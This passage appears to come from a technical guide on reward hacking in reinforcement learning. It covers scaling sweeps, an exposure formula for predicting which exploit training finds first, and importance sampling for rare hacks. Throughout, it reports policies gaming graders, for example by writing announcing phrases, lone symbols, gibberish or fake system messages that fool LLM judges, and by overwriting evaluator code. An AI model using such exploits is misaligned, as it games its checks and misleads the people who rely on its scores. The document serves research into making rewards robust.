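Patching also changes the distribution the samples come from. If the attacker succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the developer blocks all 11 known kinds of exploit, the 2% estimate implies a new success rate of about 0.8%. That holds only if the attacker keeps trying the blocked exploits as often as before. The hide-and-seek agents moved on to new ones, so a developer needs a fresh batch of attempts after every patch.

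## Giving a trial policy more capacity, finer actions and better observations

Some exploits, like the one in the *NetHack* task, appear only when the agent is stronger. A developer can look for them by training a trial policy on the same reward and in the same environment as the planned policy, but with a larger network, finer control over its actions or a clearer view of its surroundings.

The developer changes one of these factors at a time and holds the rest fixed, including the training algorithm and the number of steps. Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, since a single run can miss an exploit by chance. The developer measures the proxy reward and the true reward of every trained policy. If a more powerful policy gets a lower true reward but a similar or higher proxy reward, it has probably found an exploit, and watching it act will usually show which one.

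A trial policy learns only from the score, as the planned policy will, without being told to cheat. Any exploit it uses is therefore one that on-policy training can reach, at least for a policy that strong. The attackers in the hacker-fixer loop can't provide that evidence because they are instructed to cheat.

### How each factor opens exploits

Suppose Π is the set of policies that the planned system could become, and the trial system could become any of these and others besides, making a larger set Π′. Then

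highest proxy reward in Π′ ≥ highest proxy reward in Π

because the trial system could always fall back on the planned system's best behavior. The true reward has no such guarantee. The policy with the highest proxy reward in Π′ may have a much lower true reward than the one in Π.

A larger network can make finer distinctions between situations. Suppose an exploit gains 1 point in one situation and loses 3 in a similar one that is equally common. A small network that treats the two alike scores best by avoiding the exploit, but a larger network can learn to use it only in the first situation.

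The policy also has to identify which situation it is in. With the same gain and loss, the exploit is worth trying only if the chance of being in the right situation is above 75%. The policy will therefore avoid the exploit if its sensor is right 70% of the time, but use it if the sensor is right 90% of the time.

Finer actions matter when an exploit needs precision. If an exploit works only for accelerations within a window 0.1 units wide, a policy that can choose only whole units has an allowed action in about one such window in ten, while a policy that can choose in steps of 0.1 has one in every window.

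For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent to finer actions is a full command line instead of a few fixed tools. Letting the agent read the verifier's code gives it better observations.

More capacity, finer actions and better observations expand what a policy could do, but training doesn't always find the best available policy. A larger network may therefore fail to learn an exploit that it could represent.

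### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran these sweeps in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens, loosens or maintains social-distancing rules for a population modeled on Austin, Texas. The third environment is the Atari game *Riverraid*. In the fourth, the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

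The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Four gave the right goals the wrong weights, four replaced, added or left out a goal, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. The table shows how the true reward changed as they made the policy's network larger.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward with larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No drop |
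| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sharp drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Sharp drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sharp drop |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No drop |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Sharp drop |
| *Riverraid* | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No drop |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | No drop |
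| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Gradual drop |

The clearest case is the highway merge, where small networks let a car join the traffic and larger ones parked it on the ramp. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 highway cars travel at 30 meters per second if nobody merges, and that a merging car slows everyone to 27. The average speed, which is the proxy reward, is 27 if the car merges and 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 if it parks, counting the parked car as 0. But over a 3-kilometer stretch, parking raises the average commute from 111 seconds to at least 124 if the parked car is still waiting after ten minutes. At these speeds, parking gives a higher proxy reward whenever there are more than nine highway cars for each parked one.

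Above a certain size, the policies switched from merging to stopping, rather than hesitating a little longer on the ramp with each increase in size. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition, and they found phase transitions in four of the five cases where the true reward fell.

The other drops look less like cheating. When the training reward left out political cost, policies with larger networks imposed COVID restrictions earlier, before infections were plainly visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but would be hard to defend to the public. Policies with larger networks also reduced the diabetic patient's health risk but used more insulin. A doctor might prefer that treatment, which counts as misaligned only because the researchers defined the true reward as the patient's costs.

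In *Riverraid*, the penalty for shooting turned out to be harmless. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and so collected more game points. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

To test the other factors, the researchers kept the network size fixed. In the traffic environment, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. As they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID environment, they raised the share of the population tested at random, which gave the policy a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy reward barely changed, and the true reward fell slightly. A developer who watched only the proxy would have missed both declines. The researchers also varied the length of training in *Riverraid*,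 where the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Simply checking a proxy's correlation with the true reward would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, once for a policy less than 1% of the way through training and once for the trained policy. It was lower after training but usually still high. Only the speed reward at the highway merge had a negative correlation.

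Because a policy's behavior can change suddenly after a smooth trend, "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" proposes comparing each new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagging large differences. The paper tested several such detectors, and none was the best in every environment.

### Two policy sizes against a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test the same year and got a different result. They trained GPT-3 policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter one. They expected the larger policy to over-optimize substantially faster.

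The larger policy did not overoptimize the proxy reward more than the smaller one. The true reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same size. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. It also moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps.

The researchers suggested an explanation that treats this kind of training as updating a prior, which is the policy before training. If a larger network only models the human demonstrations more accurately, its prior is better but no more biased toward the reward model's errors.

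The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a small network may have been unable to learn to park the car at the right moment. Both GPT-3 policies could already write fluent text and were at least 100 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model, so they probably had enough capacity to produce answers that it overrates.

The exploits also differ. A reward model's errors tend to grow gradually as answers move away from its training data, so a policy can gain a little at every distance. Parking on the ramp is a separate strategy that a policy either finds or doesn't. Gao and colleagues thought deliberate manipulation by stronger models might cause phase changes. They tested only two policy sizes, so they would have missed a threshold above 6 billion parameters.

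Their result does not contradict the earlier table, in which four of the nine rewards produced no drop at any size tested.

### Model size within one family

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with modern language models, and larger policies have mostly not hacked more. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A fairly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria. At intervals, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

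That share began near 39% at every size and climbed by about 25 percentage points. The proxy reward also ended at similar levels. Larger policies earned a higher reward from the stronger judges, so their answers were better even though new credits were wrong just as often. Changing the judge made far more difference than changing the policy's size. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B grading the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb.

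Judge quality also mattered most in a smaller experiment in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math against judges that saw the solution but no reference answer. In the table, the fooled share is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate since the start of training, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Onset is the estimated step at which that share reached one half.

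| Judge | Final fooled share, 0.5B | Final fooled share, 1.5B | Onset, 0.5B | Onset, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98% | 97% | 19 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 82% | 65% | 26 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 83% | 80% | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37% | 41% | 192 | 90 |

In the bottom row, the larger policy hacks a strong judge twice as fast, but this gap depends on the 50% cutoff used to mark onset. Hacking of that judge leveled off just below 50%, so small differences move the onset a lot, and three of the four small-policy runs never reached the cutoff. With a cutoff of 30%, the two policies took 49 and 45 steps. Wang concedes that two policy sizes can't rule out a threshold of the kind Pan and colleagues found.

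In one set of experiments, larger models hacked less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about pictures. The proxy reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusing. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged which outputs were hacks.

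| Parameters | Hacking rate, form-only reward | Hacking rate, reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models were damaged less, but the form-only reward was still unsafe. The 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for anything else, the hacking rate under GRPO stayed around 50% from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Under two related methods, it fell from 67% to 46% with DAPO and stayed near 67% with RLOO.

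Refusing everything is a crude exploit that even the smallest model can learn, so extra capacity doesn't help find it. A larger model also gives up more by refusing, because it could have answered the question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is consistent with this, since it found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Some exploits require the policy to understand the grader. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that showed some grasp of how the evaluator worked when researchers probed them directly. This is the closest recent parallel to the phase transitions reported in 2022.

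### Comparing models from different developers

Comparing the published hacking rates of small and large models is cheaper than training several sizes of policy, but these comparisons often favor large models. In *SpecBench* (2026), which measures coding agents, weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on hidden tests and so had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that hacking generally fell as models solved more of its programming problems, though it could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

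Such trends mix the effect of size with everything else that differs between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found high exploit rates in models whose final training was mainly reinforcement learning, and rates near zero in models that had also been trained extensively for safety and helpfulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. That training raised the rate 23-fold with no change in size, so differences between unrelated models reveal very little about the effect of size.

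Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that comparing hacking rates across models doesn't separate the effect of scale from those of training, prompting, architecture or task mix. They want reports on hacking to state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after the loophole was closed.

Using models from the same family removes some of these differences but not all. A 32-billion-parameter model and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart also differ in what they learned before reinforcement learning, including their tendency to cheat.

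### What a sweep costs

In the medical experiment, the 7-billion-parameter run used 16 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 24 GPU-days. The 14-billion-parameter run took 40 GPU-days and the 32-billion-parameter run took 128. A developer planning to train the 7-billion-parameter policy would have used about seven times as much compute on the two larger trials as on the planned run, before repeating any with a new random seed.

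Finer actions and better observations don't require a larger network. Changing the rounding step or the testing rate takes one ordinary run per setting, so it makes sense to sweep these factors first.

### When a better policy looks safer

A trial policy with more capacity is usually also better at solving the task honestly, which can hide an exploit. GRPO reinforces an exploit less when most of the other answers in its group also pass, so a policy that solves most problems honestly may barely learn an exploit that a weaker policy would adopt, even though the verifier is equally broken for both.

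Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating on their arithmetic puzzles began when the true reward stopped improving or started to drop, which suggests that policies turn to exploits once they stop making honest progress. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier coding problems led to slower and less frequent hacking. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps, to check whether the hacking was just delayed, barely changed the rates.

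The remedy is to give the stronger policy harder tasks, so that it honestly solves about the same share as the planned policy will. But harder tasks can also make cheating harder. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on two sets of coding problems and found lower cheating rates on the harder set. A developer should therefore also vary task difficulty, and count a reward as passing the stress test only if the true reward holds up where honest success is rare.

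### Sweeps that stop too early

A smooth trend across the sizes tested is weak evidence about larger ones. The largest policy in the medical sweep was less than five times the size of the smallest, and an exploit that needs more skill than the largest policy had would not have appeared in it. Hacking can also start or stop abruptly as the difficulty of the exploit changes, not only as model size does. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, researchers hid a *Wordle* solution file at six levels of difficulty, from lying in plain sight to encrypted and buried among other files. Two models used the file every time at the easiest level and never at the other five.

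A fix that reduces reward hacking in small models can even increase it in larger ones, so testing only on small models can mislead. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested retraining flawed models on model-generated labels. This reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in no runs on models with 70 billion, where the average rate rose. The researchers suspect that larger models hack more coherently, which makes the habit harder to disturb.

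Not every result changes with scale. Deng and colleagues found that hacking dynamics learned on a 0.6-billion-parameter policy carried over to one with 4 billion. Still, the trial policy should be clearly stronger than the planned policy, because a sweep that ends at the planned size leaves no margin for a main run that trains longer or starts from a better model. A capability threshold for hacking that lies well beyond the trial policy won't affect this run, but the developer will need to repeat the sweep before reusing the reward for a larger model.

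## Which known exploits training actually finds

Training trial policies across a range of settings shows which exploits training can reach, but each setting takes a full training run. If a search has already produced a list of exploits, a few thousand samples from the policy to be trained can be enough to estimate which exploit training will pick up first. This is often not the exploit that fools the grader most reliably.

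### Counting rewarded exploits

On-policy training reinforces an exploit only when the policy writes it and the grader accepts it, so exposure multiplies the exploit's propensity p by its false-positive rate f. Multiplying again by N, the number of answers that the policy writes per training step, gives the number of rewarded exploits per step:

exposure = N × p × f

With 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 4% of answers and fools the grader 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1 rewards per step. An exploit that makes up 0.3% of answers and fools the grader 90% of the time earns 256 × 0.003 × 0.9 = 0.7. The second exploit would look worse in a test of the grader alone, but the policy collects nearly nine times as many rewards from the first.

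The formula treats p and f as unrelated across prompts. Suppose a policy uses an exploit on only a tenth of the prompts, and those are the only prompts on which the grader accepts it. Multiplying the two averages then understates the exposure tenfold. The propensity also describes the policy before training but changes from the first update, so exposure is most informative about the beginning of a run.

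### Judges that accept empty answers

Much of what researchers know about fooling judges comes from training runs that went wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a policy whose answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write a phrase announcing a solution and then stop. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution but kept accepting these.

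The researchers collected ten such phrases and symbols and tried them on many judges. This table gives the average share of general-knowledge and reasoning questions on which each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.0% |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 4.6% |
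| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |

A low average can hide a serious flaw. General-Verifier, for example, accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a different test set, MATH. Retraining worked well against these exploits. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data, its false-positive rate fell to nearly zero on all five test sets.

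In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also learned about exploits from a failed run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems, with a small judge model giving a second opinion whenever a rule-based program rejected an answer. They tried two judges, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and a copy of it that they had fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers. But after about 450 steps of training against it, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. The policy was writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Training against the off-the-shelf judge produced no hacking.

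The researchers then built 13 types of exploit around these two and measured how often each judge accepted them. Here are six of the types.

| Type of exploit | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Claim of a proof | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Lone symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Verdict in web formatting | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Planted verdict | 5.3% | 16.1% |

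These rates poorly predicted what happened in training. The policy hacked the fine-tuned judge with gibberish, the exploit that judge accepted least often of the six. It did not hack the original judge, although that judge accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned judge and lone symbols nearly as often.

The probe results matched the training outcome for a third judge, xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, with no reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter version accepted each of the six types at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

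### Setting the propensity by hand

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But typing one symbol takes no skill, so the policy may instead have been unlikely to type it. Lyu and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how often a policy wrote each exploit.

The audit used one fixed string for each of 14 types, Huang's 13 plus the announcing phrases from Zhao and colleagues. A judge's false-positive rate for a string was the share of 471 math problems on which it accepted that string. Using exact strings mattered because a judge's rate for one string could differ from its average for the whole type by up to 67 percentage points. Each of the seven judges had the same prompt and settings in the audit as in training.

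The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never writes these strings unprompted. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, some of which they replaced with exploits. They split the 14 exploit types into three groups, and each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, depending on its group. The doses rotated between groups across three versions of the data, so every type received every dose once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. The researchers then drew 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy at each difficulty level, about 5% of the answers in one training run, to measure how often it actually used each exploit.

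Of the 36 main runs, 24 tested four judges on both hard and easy problems, with each version of the data. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three controls started from a policy that had seen no exploits. Every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers and counted those that used a given exploit, were wrong and fooled the judge. They considered an exploit to have taken hold once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

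Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate alone is still a good filter. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked a random exploit that took hold above a random one that didn't 93.7% of the time. Exposure did so 97.4% of the time and propensity 84.7%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance, at 37.9% compared with 50%. Most exploits fail against most judges, so testing the grader rules out most of the list. Propensity matters for choosing among the rest.

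No exploit took hold in any main run at an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. This threshold came from the runs with the first four judges, and it correctly predicted whether hacking would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three.

The same measurements explain why Huang's two judges gave different results. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of the problems and a phrase announcing a solution on 61%, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. Training against the fine-tuned judge led to hacking in all three runs on hard problems. Training the same three policies against the original led to hacking once, in the only run where its highest exposure passed 1.92.

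### Two exploits at a time

The fine-tuning data in the main runs contained far more exploits than a real dataset is likely to. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one exploit while the false-positive rate or the propensity pointed to the other, and they recorded the prediction before training. The table shows the first of the two runs for each pair.

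| Judge | Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | First |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never took hold |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | First |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Announcing phrase | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Took over later |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | First |
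| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never took hold |

The exploit with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. Claiming a proof lost to the competing exploit in the first pair but won in the third, even though the same judge accepted it 90% of the time in both. Only the policy's propensity to claim a proof and the competing exploit differed between the two pairs.

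### Why only hard problems led to hacking

Problems counted as easy if the original policy solved them five to seven times in eight tries, and hard if it solved them once or twice. None of the runs on easy problems ended in hacking, even though some exploits there had exposures as high as 9.4.

The explanation is that GRPO reinforces an accepted answer less when more of its group also passes. If the grader accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, an accepted answer beats the mean reward by 1 − q, and dividing by the standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), gives

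advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, so the advantage is about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

This understates the difference, because an exploit also loses ground whenever the grader rejects it. Averaged over successes and failures, its advantage is proportional to

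(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time scores about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. On easy problems the judge accepts it slightly less often than an average answer, so training mildly discourages it there. Multiplying this score by the propensity gives a refined version of exposure. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, this version raised the ranking figure from 97.4% to 99.3%, mostly by ranking exploits on easy problems lower.

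However, training can also find exploits when the task is easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a small Llama model to write short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences. The reward also included a hidden bonus for using the unrelated word "silver". When the model earned task credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never did, half of its answers contained "silver" after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule, which the model always satisfied, counted, and 77 steps when seven rules each earned partial credit and the model could still improve.

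The bonus was added to the task score, so using the word could raise the reward even for an answer that already had full marks. Under a pass-or-fail grader, a correct answer can't score any higher, which is probably why easy problems protected Lyu's policies. A developer who uses a graded reward should expect exploits on both very easy and very hard problems.

### What a patch changes

A developer who finds several exploits may be able to fix only some of them at first. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one exploit, after recording predictions for each.

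In two of these runs, blocking the exploit with the highest false-positive rate did not change which exploit took hold first. In the third, blocking the exploit that had won before led the policy to adopt the one with the next-highest exposure. In the fourth, the previous winner was again blocked, but this time exposure wrongly predicted that the policy would adopt the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the message had almost no advantage, and the policy adopted the claim of authority instead. The refined score would have ruled out the message but predicted another wrong exploit, the claim of a proof.

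Blocking a previously winning exploit delayed hacking by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another. Fixing exploits one at a time, starting with those the grader accepts most often, can therefore take a lot of effort without changing the result of training.

### Why the first exploit may not last

In four of the two-exploit runs, the losing exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the winner. In three of those four, the losing exploit later took over, 10, 20 and 130 steps after the winner did, and by step 300 it had completely replaced the winner. Its exposure at the start of those three runs was only 0.89 to 1.46.

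The average acceptance rate in each group, q, accounts for this. Early on, most answers are honest attempts at hard problems, and any exploit that the judge accepts more often than those has an advantage. Once the first exploit fills most of the group, q rises to that exploit's false-positive rate. If that rate is 61%, another exploit accepted 90% of the time scores (0.90 − 0.61)/√(0.61 × 0.39) = 0.59, and one accepted 30% of the time scores −0.64. Only exploits that the judge accepts more often than the first one can still spread.

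A rival exploit also has to stay in the policy's outputs until it is worth more than the first. In the remaining run, the policy had stopped writing the rival exploit by then, and the first exploit was not replaced. Exposure is therefore a good guide to which exploit appears first, but the false-positive rate matters more for which one a long run ends with.

### How far the result reaches

All of this evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with hacking started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. With each starting policy counted once and the two-exploit runs included, exposure gave the right prediction for all nine policies, propensity for four, and the false-positive rate for two.

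The artificial seeding is a bigger limitation. Natural data may contain many different faults, each rare, instead of one string repeated 40 times. Together, these faults can be common. Rajan checked 873 examples from the data used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these are probably honest mistakes, but a policy that learns from them starts reinforcement learning with some habit of writing code that passes tests without being correct.

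### Coding exploits that models had to be told about

Experiments with coding problems show how long a known exploit can go unused. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduces djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier provides the true reward. The exploits range from adding a particular comment to tampering with the inputs the verifier uses to compute the expected output. Every problem description includes a hint, written as a specification, log or error message, that the model could use to work out the flaw.

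The researchers expected reinforcement learning to find these exploits. They trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varied the mix of exploits and the settings, and in some versions gave the model feedback on a first attempt. Hacking rose very slowly, if at all. In one example run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests were not thorough enough to catch. The models learned to hack readily only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

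A follow-up experiment measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their propensity to use them. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A stress test that instructs agents to cheat would have rated the two models as equally dangerous.

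Later work by the group supports this account. In August 2026 it built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on thousands of documents describing the djinn exploits. When prompted to hack, the model used an exploit in 2.1% of attempts, against 0.9% for the ordinary model. Nearly all the increase came from three types of exploit that the ordinary model already used, so the model did not learn to use the other types from the documents.

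When the group trained this model with GRPO on problem sets rich in those three types, the model was exploiting almost every problem within tens of steps. On problem sets where those types were rarer, exploitation did not become common. The exposure formula predicts this, since a lower proportion of exploitable problems reduces the share of answers that contain a working exploit.

### A flaw that training found first

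Exposure can be calculated only for known exploits. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where training found an exploit before people did. In this benchmark, an agent uses simulated phone apps to send messages, update calendars and book rides. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of reference actions. It checks details such as message IDs exactly and uses a language model to judge free text.

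On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model without the exact checks.

The researchers also used an early version of the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, the policy learned to fill that message with strings that looked like program code. The strings became increasingly complex until they overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong answers. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped the hacking in later runs.

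Accuracy on a fixed sample of runs covers only the kinds of output in that sample, and a policy in training keeps producing new kinds. The code's growing complexity suggests that the policy started with a version of the exploit that worked only occasionally and that training improved it. The false-positive rate of that first version would have underestimated the danger.

The announcing phrases that Zhao and colleagues studied and the symbols and gibberish in Huang's list were discovered in the same way. Earlier checks had therefore missed some of the known exploits that researchers now use to test graders.

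### False alarms and misses

A search that tests only the grader mostly produces false alarms. In Lyu and colleagues' 33 main runs with seeded exploits, only 14 of the 462 observable combinations of run and exploit took hold. The judge rejected some of the other exploits, while others failed because the policy rarely wrote them, the problems were easy, or another exploit took hold first. Any of these conditions could change, as when the vulnerability of Huang's original judge looked like a false alarm with one policy but Lyu's fine-tuned policy hacked that judge.

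Sometimes testing the grader is enough to predict how training will turn out. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) creates seven faulty versions of an exact verifier and measures their errors on generated test cases before any training. Two measures of those errors, including their direction, predicted which of four outcomes a 4-billion-parameter policy would reach. Verifiers that were too lenient led to hacking. The policy's propensity to exploit the grader probably matters less for faults like these, which may reward mistakes it already makes often.

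Misses are more dangerous because a developer has no reason to look again. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy's early attempts failed and it gave up, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time while solving 1.2% of the problems. Measured before training, the false-positive rate of such clumsy attempts would have been near zero, and so would the estimated exposure.

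An exploit with low exposure can also take hold under a different training recipe. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, a model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start. At 128 stories per step, that is an exposure of 0.2, about a tenth of the level below which nothing took hold in Lyu's runs. After 100 steps it appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still rising. The model didn't have to give up an honest answer to include the word, and the learning rate was 100 times as high as Lyu's. A developer who uses an exposure cutoff has to calibrate it on the recipe planned for the main run.

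## Estimating when training will find an exploit

Developers can use exposure to rank known exploits only if they can measure how often the policy produces them, and some exploits are too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose a policy writes 4,000 answers and none is a hack. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.075%. The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.075%. As a rule of thumb, after zero hacks in n samples, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

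A rate that low can still matter over a whole training run. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples to measure a starting policy, but each of their training runs drew 76,800. At 0.075%, a run would contain about 58 hacks, or one every five steps. Lowering the bound to one expected hack per run would take about 230,000 samples with no hacks, three times as many as the run itself draws.

The bound also assumes that the samples are independent, but answers to the same problem are not. Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 250 problems. Suppose a policy always hacks on one problem in 1,000 and never on the others. Its average rate of 0.1% is above the bound, yet 250 randomly chosen problems would include no vulnerable ones 78% of the time. Sampling one answer to each of 4,000 problems would miss them only 2% of the time.

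### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then correcting for the change. Let p(text) be the policy's probability of writing a text and q(text) a second model's probability of writing it. Then

chance that the policy hacks = average over texts from the second model of [hack × p(text) / q(text)]

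where "hack" is 1 if the text is a hack and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 answers, a policy opens its reasoning with a plan to cheat, and that it then cheats 20% of the time. Plain sampling would find about one such hack per 500,000 answers. A second model opens with the same plan in a tenth of its answers. The developer draws 1,000 openings from the second model and lets the policy finish each one. About 100 of them contain the plan and 20 end in a hack. Each hack is weighted by the plan's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the second model, which is 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated hack rate is therefore 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two in a million, which matches the true rate of one in 500,000.

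The estimate goes wrong if the policy mostly cheats in ways that the second model rarely starts. Suppose the policy also uses an innocent-looking opening in one of every 1,000 answers and goes on to cheat in 2% of those, making these hacks ten times as common as the planned ones. If the second model writes that opening once in a million tries, 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be too low by a factor of 11. If a draw does contain the opening and ends in a hack, that one hack has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimate to about 100%.

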